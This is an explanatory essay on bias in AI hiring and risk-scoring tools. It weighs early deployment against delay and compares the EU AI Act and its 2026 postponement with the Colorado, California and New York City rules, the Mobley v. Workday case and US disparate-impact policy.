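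The weak point is that the developer does the weighing. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) call fairness a political question and observe that developers rarely consult the people their systems are used to judge. A company could carefully document its reasons for selling Tool 2 and still leave group B worse off.

### One tool in place of many screeners

Tool 1 looks less attractive if many employers use it. Suppose 10,000 qualified applicants from group B each apply to three employers. If each employer's screeners independently reject 30% of them, all three employers reject 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%, or 270 people. If all three employers buy Tool 1 and it gives each applicant the same answer every time, all three reject the same 24%, or 2,400 people. Each employer makes fewer mistakes than before, but about nine times as many qualified applicants are rejected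 by all three.

Those figures are extremes, because recruiters share prejudices and employers look for different things. The pymetrics records show a smaller effect in the same direction. Marin-Llobet and colleagues worry that the problem could be much larger with language models, because hundreds of millions of people use just a few of them.

A shared tool has the advantage that a single repair can reach every customer. Waiting, however, does little about shared mistakes. After another year of testing, Tool 1 might treat the groups equally, but it would still wrongly reject the same people at every employer that uses it. Employers could reduce that harm by using different suppliers or by having a person review some of the rejected applicants.

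### Risk without consent

The employer gets the savings from a hiring tool, while people who did not agree to its use bear its errors. Wang and colleagues treat choice as a matter of degree. A jobseeker can usually try other companies with other criteria, but a defendant faces a single court, so the court owes a stronger justification. They also hold a system that imposes a burden, such as jail, to a higher standard than one that provides an opportunity. By their reasoning, a hiring tool needs more justification as more employers adopt it, because applicants have fewer ways to avoid it.

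A defender of early deployment can answer that nobody consents to a prejudiced recruiter either, so if lack of consent ruled out Tool 1, it would rule out the screeners too. That answer is sound but incomplete, because a new tool also moves errors from some people to others. Suppose Tool 1 would reject only 1,000 of the 3,000 people from group B whom the screeners wrongly reject. It would then avoid 2,000 of the screeners' errors but wrongly reject 1,400 others whom the screeners would have interviewed. There would still be 600 fewer wrong rejections overall, but those 1,400 people would have a complaint that isn't visible in the total. In the bail simulation too, some defendants whom judges would have released went to jail.

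Employers could avoid harming anyone new by interviewing everyone whom either the screeners or the tool picked. Only the 1,000 people whom both rejected would lose out. But employers would have to hold more interviews, many of them with unqualified applicants.

### Whether the repair arrives

Advocates of early deployment promise to correct the tool later. Suppose engineers could cut Tool 1's error rate for group B from 24% to 12%, either before or after release.

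| Policy | Qualified B applicants wrongly rejected over five years |
|---|---|
| Deploy now, repair after one year | 7,200 |
| Keep the screeners for one year, then deploy the repaired tool | 7,800 |
| Deploy now, repair after two years | 8,400 |
| Keep the screeners for three years, then deploy the repaired tool | 11,400 |
| Deploy now, never repair | 12,000 |

Deploying now is better for group B than waiting a year if the repair arrives within 18 months. Moschella would trust commercial incentives to produce the repair, but incentives can also discourage it, as they did when British police gave up a less biased setting because it produced fewer leads. A rule that bars a company from selling the tool until it's repaired gives the company a reason to hurry.

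Waiting has a matching weakness, because testers can always ask for one more test. In this example, a three-year wait is almost as bad for group B as deploying a tool that nobody ever repairs. Anyone who proposes waiting therefore needs to state the standard the tool must meet and how long testing will take.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues suggest several ways to press developers to keep reducing bias after release, borrowed from other industries. Regulators could set a minimum standard and tighten it over time, as they do for refrigerators. They could also tax models in proportion to their bias and use, as the United States taxes inefficient cars. Developers could share liability with their customers, and bear more of it if they concealed a bias. The commentary does not specify the standards or tax rates.

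### The comparison with drug approval

The same commentary compares AI models with medicines. A company has to test a drug for side effects before selling it. If it finds some, regulators may still allow the drug but restrict its use in vulnerable patients. Marin-Llobet and colleagues propose that regulators could similarly bar highly biased models from high-stakes uses.

The case for testing is in one respect stronger for hiring tools than for drugs. Patients usually accept a drug's risks because they hope to benefit from it themselves, whereas job applicants bear the risk of a tool's errors largely so that an employer can save time.

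But researchers typically test a new drug against a placebo or an existing treatment, and a drug with serious side effects can win approval if the disease is worse. A regulator following this approach would have to measure the human screeners too. It could then approve Tool 1, which serves group B better than the screeners do, and refuse Tool 2. Barring every highly biased model without such a comparison would be stricter than drug regulation.

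The comparison works less well for the product itself. A pill contains the same ingredients in every hospital, whereas a language model's hiring decisions can change when an employer adds a paragraph about its culture to the prompt. An approval would therefore have to cover a particular use, including its instructions and threshold, and lapse if any of these changed. Doctors also usually agree on whether a patient had a heart attack, while regulators would first have to choose among conflicting measures of bias.

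Drug testing continues after a drug goes on sale. American regulators approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a later trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Anyone who uses drug testing as a model for AI should want AI systems tested both before and after release.

### Whether to build the tool at all

Abeba Birhane's question, whether a tool is necessary at all, comes before any test for bias. She told Axios that bias is "not a problem we can solve with maths". She criticised the program that claimed to identify people's sexuality from photographs and another that tried to guess their ethnicity. Making such programs equally accurate for everyone would not help the people they expose. An unbiased program for identifying gay people would endanger gay people of every race equally.

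Those are easy cases, because almost nobody has a good reason to want such a program. But a supermarket with 500 applicants for ten jobs has to choose among them somehow, and a hospital has to decide which patients get a nurse's time.

Wang and colleagues address these harder cases. They object to what they call predictive optimization, which is using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. A college does this if it admits applicants by their predicted first-year grades, but not if it admits everyone above a certain test score. The researchers collected 47 possible examples and chose eight with especially serious consequences, including COMPAS, the patient-ranking program and a hiring system. They checked each one for seven flaws. Some flaws, such as biased proxies and conflicting measures of fairness,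 are already familiar, but others would remain even if a system treated every group alike.

One objection is that a correct prediction may not show what to do. A program may correctly flag a student as likely to drop out, but if she is about to move to another city, extra tutoring won't keep her. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which reminding defendants of their court dates reduced the number who missed them. This is a strong objection to the bail study, which compares two ways of choosing whom to jail, because reminders might have made some of the jailing unnecessary under either one.

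Another flaw is that people's lives are hard to predict. COMPAS was no more accurate than volunteers with little or no experience of criminal justice, and a formula that used two facts about each defendant did about as well as COMPAS with 137. The critics also re-examine a proposal by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and others to give fewer hip and knee replacements to patients who would probably die within a year. By the proposal's figures, reassigning the riskiest tenth of operations would avoid 10,512 futile ones but postpone 38,533 for people who would have survived the year.

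Appeals also use up much of the time that the system was supposed to save, because people can contest a decision only if someone explains it and reviews their complaint. Another problem is that people learn to give the answers that a system rewards. COMPAS asks defendants whether they agree that "a hungry person has a right to steal", and a defendant who wants a low risk score will say no.

Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless their developers show otherwise, and offer 27 questions for developers to answer. They exempt trivial uses, such as predicting who might want a holiday advert.

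They had only partial or circumstantial evidence for more than half of the 56 combinations of system and flaw, and they attribute this partly to the companies' secrecy. Many of the flaws also affect judges and recruiters, who can't predict the future either and seldom explain their decisions well. Although volunteers may have matched COMPAS, judges in New York did worse than a program.

Wang and colleagues answer that there are alternatives besides unaided human judgment. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, American authorities set priorities using simple categories such as age and occupation, which people could understand and argue about. For jobs or college places, an institution could set a minimum standard and draw lots among those who meet it.

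The better a tool predicts, the more its user loses by replacing it with a lottery. In the earlier supermarket example, 72 of the 83 people the tool recommended were qualified. If the chain drew 83 of its 200 applicants at random, about 37 would be qualified. A minimum standard would narrow the difference, but giving up a tool that accurate would still be a substantial loss. If a tool barely beats chance, its user loses almost nothing by switching to a lottery, which treats everyone who meets the standard alike.

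Wang and colleagues concede that lotteries may be unsuitable for bail, and that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harm. They are therefore closer to demanding proof than to calling for a ban.

### What evidence could settle

Much of this dispute is about facts that can be measured, such as whether an industry has Tool 1 or Tool 2 and how long a repair takes. The opening example left out another of these facts, which is whether more interviews lead to more jobs. Suppose the industry has 3,000 vacancies and hires at random from the qualified people it interviews. With human screeners, group B gets 1,400 of the jobs. With Tool 1, it gets more interviews but only about 1,373 jobs, because the tool finds even more qualified people from group A to compete for them. In that case, a year's delay does not harm group B.

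Other disagreements would remain even with complete data. Suppose everyone accepts the figures for Tool 1 and there are enough jobs for every qualified person employers interview. Someone who wants as few wrongful rejections as possible will deploy it, and so will someone who cares most about the worse-off group, since group B does better too. Someone who thinks the gap itself is an injustice may still refuse, but must then accept 600 more rejections in group B for each year of delay. The first two people would disagree about Tool 2, which reduces total wrongful rejections only by making the worse-off group even worse off.

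Who should bear the burden of proof is also partly a question of values, and it matters most when the figures are missing, as they usually are for an employer's own screeners. Wang and colleagues would keep the tool out of use until its developer had justified it. Moschella sees the decision as a familiar matter of weighing costs, benefits and risks.

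## What the law requires before and after deployment

Legislators have assigned the burden of proof in different ways. If the supermarket chain used the same hiring tool in Paris, Denver, Los Angeles and New York, the main legal duty would apply at different times, and sometimes to different companies, depending on the city.

| Law | Main duty | When the duty falls | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider looks for bias and reduces it | Before sale, with monitoring afterwards | 2 December 2027 for hiring tools |
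| Colorado's 2024 act | Provider and deployer take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Before and during use | Never took effect |
| Colorado's 2026 act | The deployer gives notice, explains bad outcomes and offers human review | Around each decision | 1 January 2027 |
| California's privacy rules | The deployer gives notice and, in some cases, a way to opt out | Around each decision | 1 January 2027 |
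| New York City's Local Law 144 | The employer gets an independent audit and publishes the results | Before use, then yearly | Enforced since July 2023 |
| US discrimination law | Whoever discriminates is liable | After the harm | In force |

### Europe's duty before sale

The European Union (EU) adopted its AI Act in 2024. Since February 2025, the law has banned a few uses of AI outright, including programs that infer someone's race or sexual orientation from their face or body. It classes other uses as high-risk and allows them under conditions. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates borrowers.

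The European Commission's *Article 10* page reproduces the main duty on bias, which falls on the provider. The provider must examine its training and test data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination or harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and take appropriate measures against those it finds. The data must be "sufficiently representative" and suit the place and people the system is meant for, so a provider that trained a tool on German applicants would have to check whether its data also suit Portugal. The provider must also consider what its data are supposed to measure, which was the problem with the American patient-ranking program. Article 10 singles out systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, as in predictive policing.

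The act sets no numerical limit on bias. It assumes that a provider who knows the intended use can find the important biases in advance. The legislators didn't rely completely on that assumption, since the act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale.

For most high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider checks its own compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, outside assessment is mainly for biometric systems, such as face recognition, and even their providers can often avoid it by following official standards in full. A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial change, unless the system keeps learning and the provider planned and documented the change at the outset. The Commission can extend outside assessment to other uses if self-assessment works badly. Even a provider that assesses itself honestly can miss a lot, as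 pymetrics did.

### The postponement

The EU has postponed the duties for hiring tools and other stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It has also moved the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028.

The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on the change to the AI Act on 16 June 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) dates the governments' vote to 29 June. The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025) says the EU adopted the change on 29 May, which is probably a mistake for 29 June. The law entered into force on 27 July, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports, six days before the original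 deadline.

The official reasons are in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The technical standards describing how providers can comply were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise providers, and these delays made compliance more expensive than expected. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025 that it later extended to August 2025. The standards bodies missed both dates, and the first standard, on quality management, became official only in October 2026.

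Critics attacked the change for opposite reasons. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls it more cosmetic than real. She argues that the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the change only gives the EU more time. The Commission proposed the change in November 2025 as part of a wider package on digital law. By then, 127 civil-society groups and trade unions had called the package the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history.

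How much harm the delay does depends on what the duty would have achieved. If it had led the supermarket's supplier to repair a tool that wrongly rejects 50 extra people a month, sixteen months of delay would mean 800 more wrong rejections. But without standards or supervisors, the supplier might have produced documents and changed little. Ordinary discrimination law still applies in the meantime, as it did to Facebook's job adverts in the Netherlands.

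A less noticed exemption for existing products may matter more than the dates. A provider that lawfully sells one copy of a high-risk system before the new deadline can keep selling that type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. (The 2024 act made an exception for systems intended for public authorities, which had to comply by August 2030.) The EU wanted to spare providers from recertifying old products, but the exemption may also discourage them from correcting bias. A supplier could sell a biased tool unchanged for years, but might have to meet every requirement in the act if it redesigned the tool to remove the bias.

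### Sensitive data for bias tests

To compare how a tool treats different ethnic groups, testers must know or estimate who belongs to each group. European privacy law restricts the use of this information, giving special protection to data about ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, among other characteristics. Sex and age aren't on that list, so comparing men with women was already easier.

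The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use specially protected data to find and correct bias, if strictly necessary. The 2026 regulation moves this permission to a new Article 4a and extends it to companies that deploy high-risk systems and to makers and users of other AI. The supermarket chain could now use applicants' ethnicity to test a tool it had bought. It would first have to establish that other data, including artificial or anonymised records, would not be enough. It would also have to restrict access, record its reasons and delete the data once it had corrected the bias.

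The permission already applies, so providers can prepare before the duty starts. Those newly covered by the extension may use it, but the regulation does not require them to look for bias. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities had asked for the practice to remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, according to the National Law Review.

The safeguards protect applicants from misuse of their data but may hinder outside checks. The company can't give other parties access to the data, which seems to rule out handing it to independent researchers, as pymetrics did. Once the company has deleted the data, nobody can use it to check whether the repair worked.

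### The draft standard on bias

Article 10 doesn't define an acceptable result, so much depends on a technical standard called prEN 18283. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the act. Work on prEN 18283 began in November 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page from DIN, Germany's standards body, and the standard was still a draft in November 2026.

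According to Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, a provider following the draft first identifies the groups at risk, starting from the list in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes sex, ethnic origin, disability and age. For each risk, the provider chooses a measure of bias and justifies the choice, since no system can satisfy every measure. Before it runs any test, it sets the largest error it will tolerate. It records all this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation.

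Setting the tolerance before measuring the gap matters because a supplier that has already measured a gap of 12 percentage points can set its tolerance at 15 and pass. The draft also places the burden of proof on showing that the system is acceptable. Suppose the supermarket's supplier chooses true positive rates as its measure and sets a tolerance of 10 points. Its tool recommends 80% of the qualified people in group A and 74% in group B.

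| Qualified people tested in each group | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured gap | 6 points | 6 points |
| Gap could plausibly be as large as | 16 points | 9 points |
| Has anyone proved there is a gap? | No | Yes |
| Has the supplier proved the gap is below 10 points? | No | Yes |

The third row gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. If critics had to prove bias, the supplier would benefit from testing few people, because the small test finds no significant gap. If the supplier has to prove that the gap is tolerable, it has a reason to collect more data, because the small test fails and the large one passes.

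Napolitano sees several weaknesses. Providers must test the data and the system's output, but testing real-world outcomes is only recommended. They share the bias profile only with the authorities, so an applicant has no right to learn in advance which measure the provider chose or how large a gap it accepted. Providers of hiring tools also assess their own compliance with the standard.

DIN describes the standard as covering bias that is "unwanted" by the provider and deployer according to their own specification, in the context of the AI Act. A narrow specification might therefore leave out a bias that applicants care about, although Article 10 would still apply. The article *Standardised bias?* raises doubts about whether standards bodies can feasibly or legitimately settle questions of fundamental rights. Engineers can specify how to test whether a system stays within a tolerance, but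 choosing that tolerance means deciding how many people may be wrongly rejected.

### Colorado's two acts

Colorado first tried to impose duties both before and after deployment. Senate Bill 24-205, signed in May 2024, would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". Companies would also have had to run risk management programs, carry out impact assessments and report to the attorney general, according to Mondaq's *Colorado replaces landmark AI Act*.

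A company can meet a duty of care even if its system has some bias. Under the 2024 act, a company that tested thoroughly would have met this duty even if an unexpected bias appeared later, but ignoring an obvious proxy for a protected trait would have breached it. The act was therefore based on the assumption that companies can foresee some biases and should be held responsible for those.

Colorado's AI act never took effect. The legislature delayed its start from February to June 2026 while it looked for a compromise. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop the act. Attorney General Phil Weiser then confirmed that he would not enforce it while a replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

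Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* notes that it leaves out the duty of care, the impact assessments and the risk management programs. The Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026) summarises what companies must do instead. Developers must tell customers about a tool's intended uses, known limits and kinds of training data. The supermarket chain would have to notify applicants before using the tool. If it turned someone down, it would have 30 days to explain, in plain language, the decision and the tool's part in it. The applicant could correct false information about herself and ask a person to reconsider.

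These rights suit mistakes that one person can recognise, such as a record listing two years' experience instead of twelve, but they are much weaker against bias. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 100 qualified people from group A and 240 from group B. A fifth of those from group A ask for a review but only a tenth of those from group B, perhaps because fewer of them expect it to help. Even if the reviewers get every case right, they reverse only 20 rejections in group A and 24 in group B. That leaves 80 and 216 people wrongly rejected, so the ratio between the groups grows from 2.4 to 2.7.

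The 2026 act doesn't require companies to look for bias before deployment, so it doesn't depend on whether they can find it then. State discrimination law still gives them a reason to look. When an automated tool leads to illegal discrimination, the developer and the deployer share liability according to their fault, though the developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as intended.

Private parties cannot sue under Colorado's new AI act itself. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030, a company gets 60 days to fix a violation, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. In effect, the act allows correction after deployment for its first three years.

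### Colorado's unfinished rules

Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules before the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the attorney general's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The Colorado Department of Law (2026) published a first draft in August and an interim draft on 6 October. When it held a hearing on 26 October, businesses still had no final text. Davis Polk's lawyers think the act's start depends on the attorney general finishing the rules in time, but the attorney general's page doesn't mention this condition.

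Whether the act applies depends on whether a tool "materially influences" a decision, which is one of the harder questions to settle. Ranking or scoring applicants can count, but only if the output is more than a trivial factor in the decision. The first draft offered a lower and a higher threshold for material influence.

Business groups want more time and a narrower test. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the duties start no earlier than twelve months after the final rules appear. The department had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw replied that the statement isn't binding and that the state had published no figures on compliance costs. That is a fair complaint about planning, although the statute had been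 public since May. The privacy group EPIC joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in calling for stronger rules.

*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the xAI lawsuit was continuing in early October and that enforcement is suspended. The suspension appears to apply to the 2024 act, which xAI challenged and the legislature has since replaced. The October draft kept 1 January as its starting date, so companies had no good reason to expect the lawsuit to spare them from complying.

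### California's rules

California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day, under the state's privacy law. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) calls the two states' thresholds vastly different. California's rules apply only to businesses that are fairly large or handle a lot of personal data, and only to technology that replaces or nearly replaces human judgment. If a recruiter in Los Angeles understands the tool's score, weighs it against the rest of the application and has the authority to overrule it, the rules don't apply. If the recruiter used the score the same way in Denver, it could easily count as material influence.

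Where California's rules do apply, people get a notice beforehand, can ask how the system reached its result and can in principle opt out. An employer can refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a person who can change the decision. It can also refuse in hiring if it uses the tool only to assess how well applicants would do the job, provided the tool works for that purpose and doesn't illegally discriminate. An employer relying on this second exception needs evidence about bias, so the opt-out rule indirectly encourages testing.

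Businesses must also assess the risks of such systems, and must assess new ones before using them. California's rules therefore rely somewhat more than Colorado's current ones on what a company can learn in advance, but they exempt many tools that only advise people.

### New York City's yearly audit

Of these laws, New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest to simply requiring employers to measure bias. An employer may use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and the employer publishes a summary. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them.

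The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and continue to use the tool, though publishing it would give rejected applicants evidence they could use in a lawsuit. The law relies on a yearly measurement to reveal bias and on publicity or the fear of lawsuits to make employers correct it. Because the results can pool data from many employers, they can miss adverse impact in particular positions.

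Few employers have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices. The other employers may not have broken the law. Some may not use such tools, and the city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the only factor in a decision, counts more than any other factor, or can overrule human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test. An employer that dislikes its audit results can conclude that its recruiters rely mainly on other factors, and outsiders can't check.

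The city has done little checking either. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years and mostly waited for more. Waiting for complaints is a poor way to find violations, since an applicant who never got a notice may not know that a tool was used. The department also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

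The evidence is therefore more useful for judging a loosely enforced law that employers can easily avoid than for judging whether yearly audits reduce bias. Nobody has compared impact ratios at employers that published audits with those at similar employers that didn't.

### Liability and the Workday case

Discrimination law applies to hiring tools whether or not it mentions AI. Under the main US statute on job discrimination, an applicant can win a case over a selection method with an adverse impact even if the employer successfully defends the method. To do so, the applicant must show that the employer refused an equally useful, less discriminatory alternative.

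The law doesn't require testing before deployment, and it doesn't specify in general which biases a company could have found. But the rule about alternatives gives a supplier a reason to compare several models before release, since an equally accurate and fairer one could later count against its customer. Companies also have a reason to avoid testing, because a test that finds bias can become evidence in court. California's Civil Rights Council addressed this in rules that took effect in October 2025, which let a court in a case about an automated hiring system consider whether the employer tested for bias, how well it tested and how it responded to the results.

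The best-known American lawsuit over such a tool is *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in 2023. Workday sells software that employers use to manage and screen applications. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

Workday argued that it couldn't be liable because it wasn't the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in northern California, let the main claims go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. She reasoned that Workday's software took part in deciding which applicants to reject. If that theory holds, a supplier can't leave all the legal risk to its customers, who often have no access to the model.

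In May 2025 Lin allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over who had used Workday's system since September 2020. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in that period. Workday denies that its software discriminates, and neither ruling decided whether it does. The legal basis for the claim is also open to dispute, because two federal appeals courts in other regions have held that the age discrimination statute doesn't let job applicants sue over adverse impact.

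In a liability case like Mobley's, a court can order the supplier to hand over data about many applicants, which may reveal a pattern that an explanation given to one applicant can't. But the process is slow. More than two years passed between Mobley's first filing and the ruling that let other applicants join, and the group includes people rejected in 2020.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

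Adverse-impact claims matter especially for AI because they don't require proof of intent, and software has no intentions. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritize enforcing them. The order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, uses the term disparate impact and states that under this kind of liability, differences in outcomes create a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination, which pushes employers to consider race to avoid being sued. Civil-rights groups, including the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, condemned the order. They regard disparate-impact liability as an essential protection against practices that look neutral but exclude people.

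The objection has some force when an employer changes its decisions only to even out the numbers, but less when the gap reveals a faulty label, as it did in the patient-ranking program.

Agencies soon acted on the order. In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close by the end of the month all remaining complaints based only on disparate impact. The complainants could still sue, but would have to pay for their own investigation. In December the Justice Department repealed its regulations against disparate impact in programs it funds. The commission's plan to rescind the four-fifths guidelines followed in July 2026.

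An executive order can't repeal a statute, so private suits such as Mobley's can continue, and states can enforce their own laws. A second order, in December 2025, directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It singled out Colorado's 2024 act, suggesting that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results. Colorado dropped the act's duty of care five months later. The order was probably not the main cause, since the governor had voiced doubts when he signed the act, and a working group had begun drafting the replacement before the order appeared.
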